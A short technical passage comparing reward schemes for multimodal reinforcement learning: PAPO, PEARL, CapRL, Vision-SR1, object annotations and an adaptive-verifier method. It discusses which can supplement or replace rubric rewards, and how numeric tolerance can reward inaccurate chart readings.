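Developers could add PAPO's term to a rubric reward, since it doesn't depend on how they score the answer. They could also use PEARL's perception questions alongside a rubric, and base those questions on the rubric's visual facts. CapRL is better suited to replacing a rubric for image descriptions. Vision-SR1 could replace the visual criteria when a question has one checkable answer, but the reward would no longer check the individual readings. Object annotations can replace only the criteria about which objects are present.

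*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) has a model choose a combination of checks for each question. The model's instructions recommend a visual grounding check in almost all cases, with a separate version for charts and diagrams. The model can add exact matching for counts, or allow small errors when the expected answer is a continuous value. For the bar chart, a tolerance that accepts 20 for 19 would again reward an inaccurate reading.
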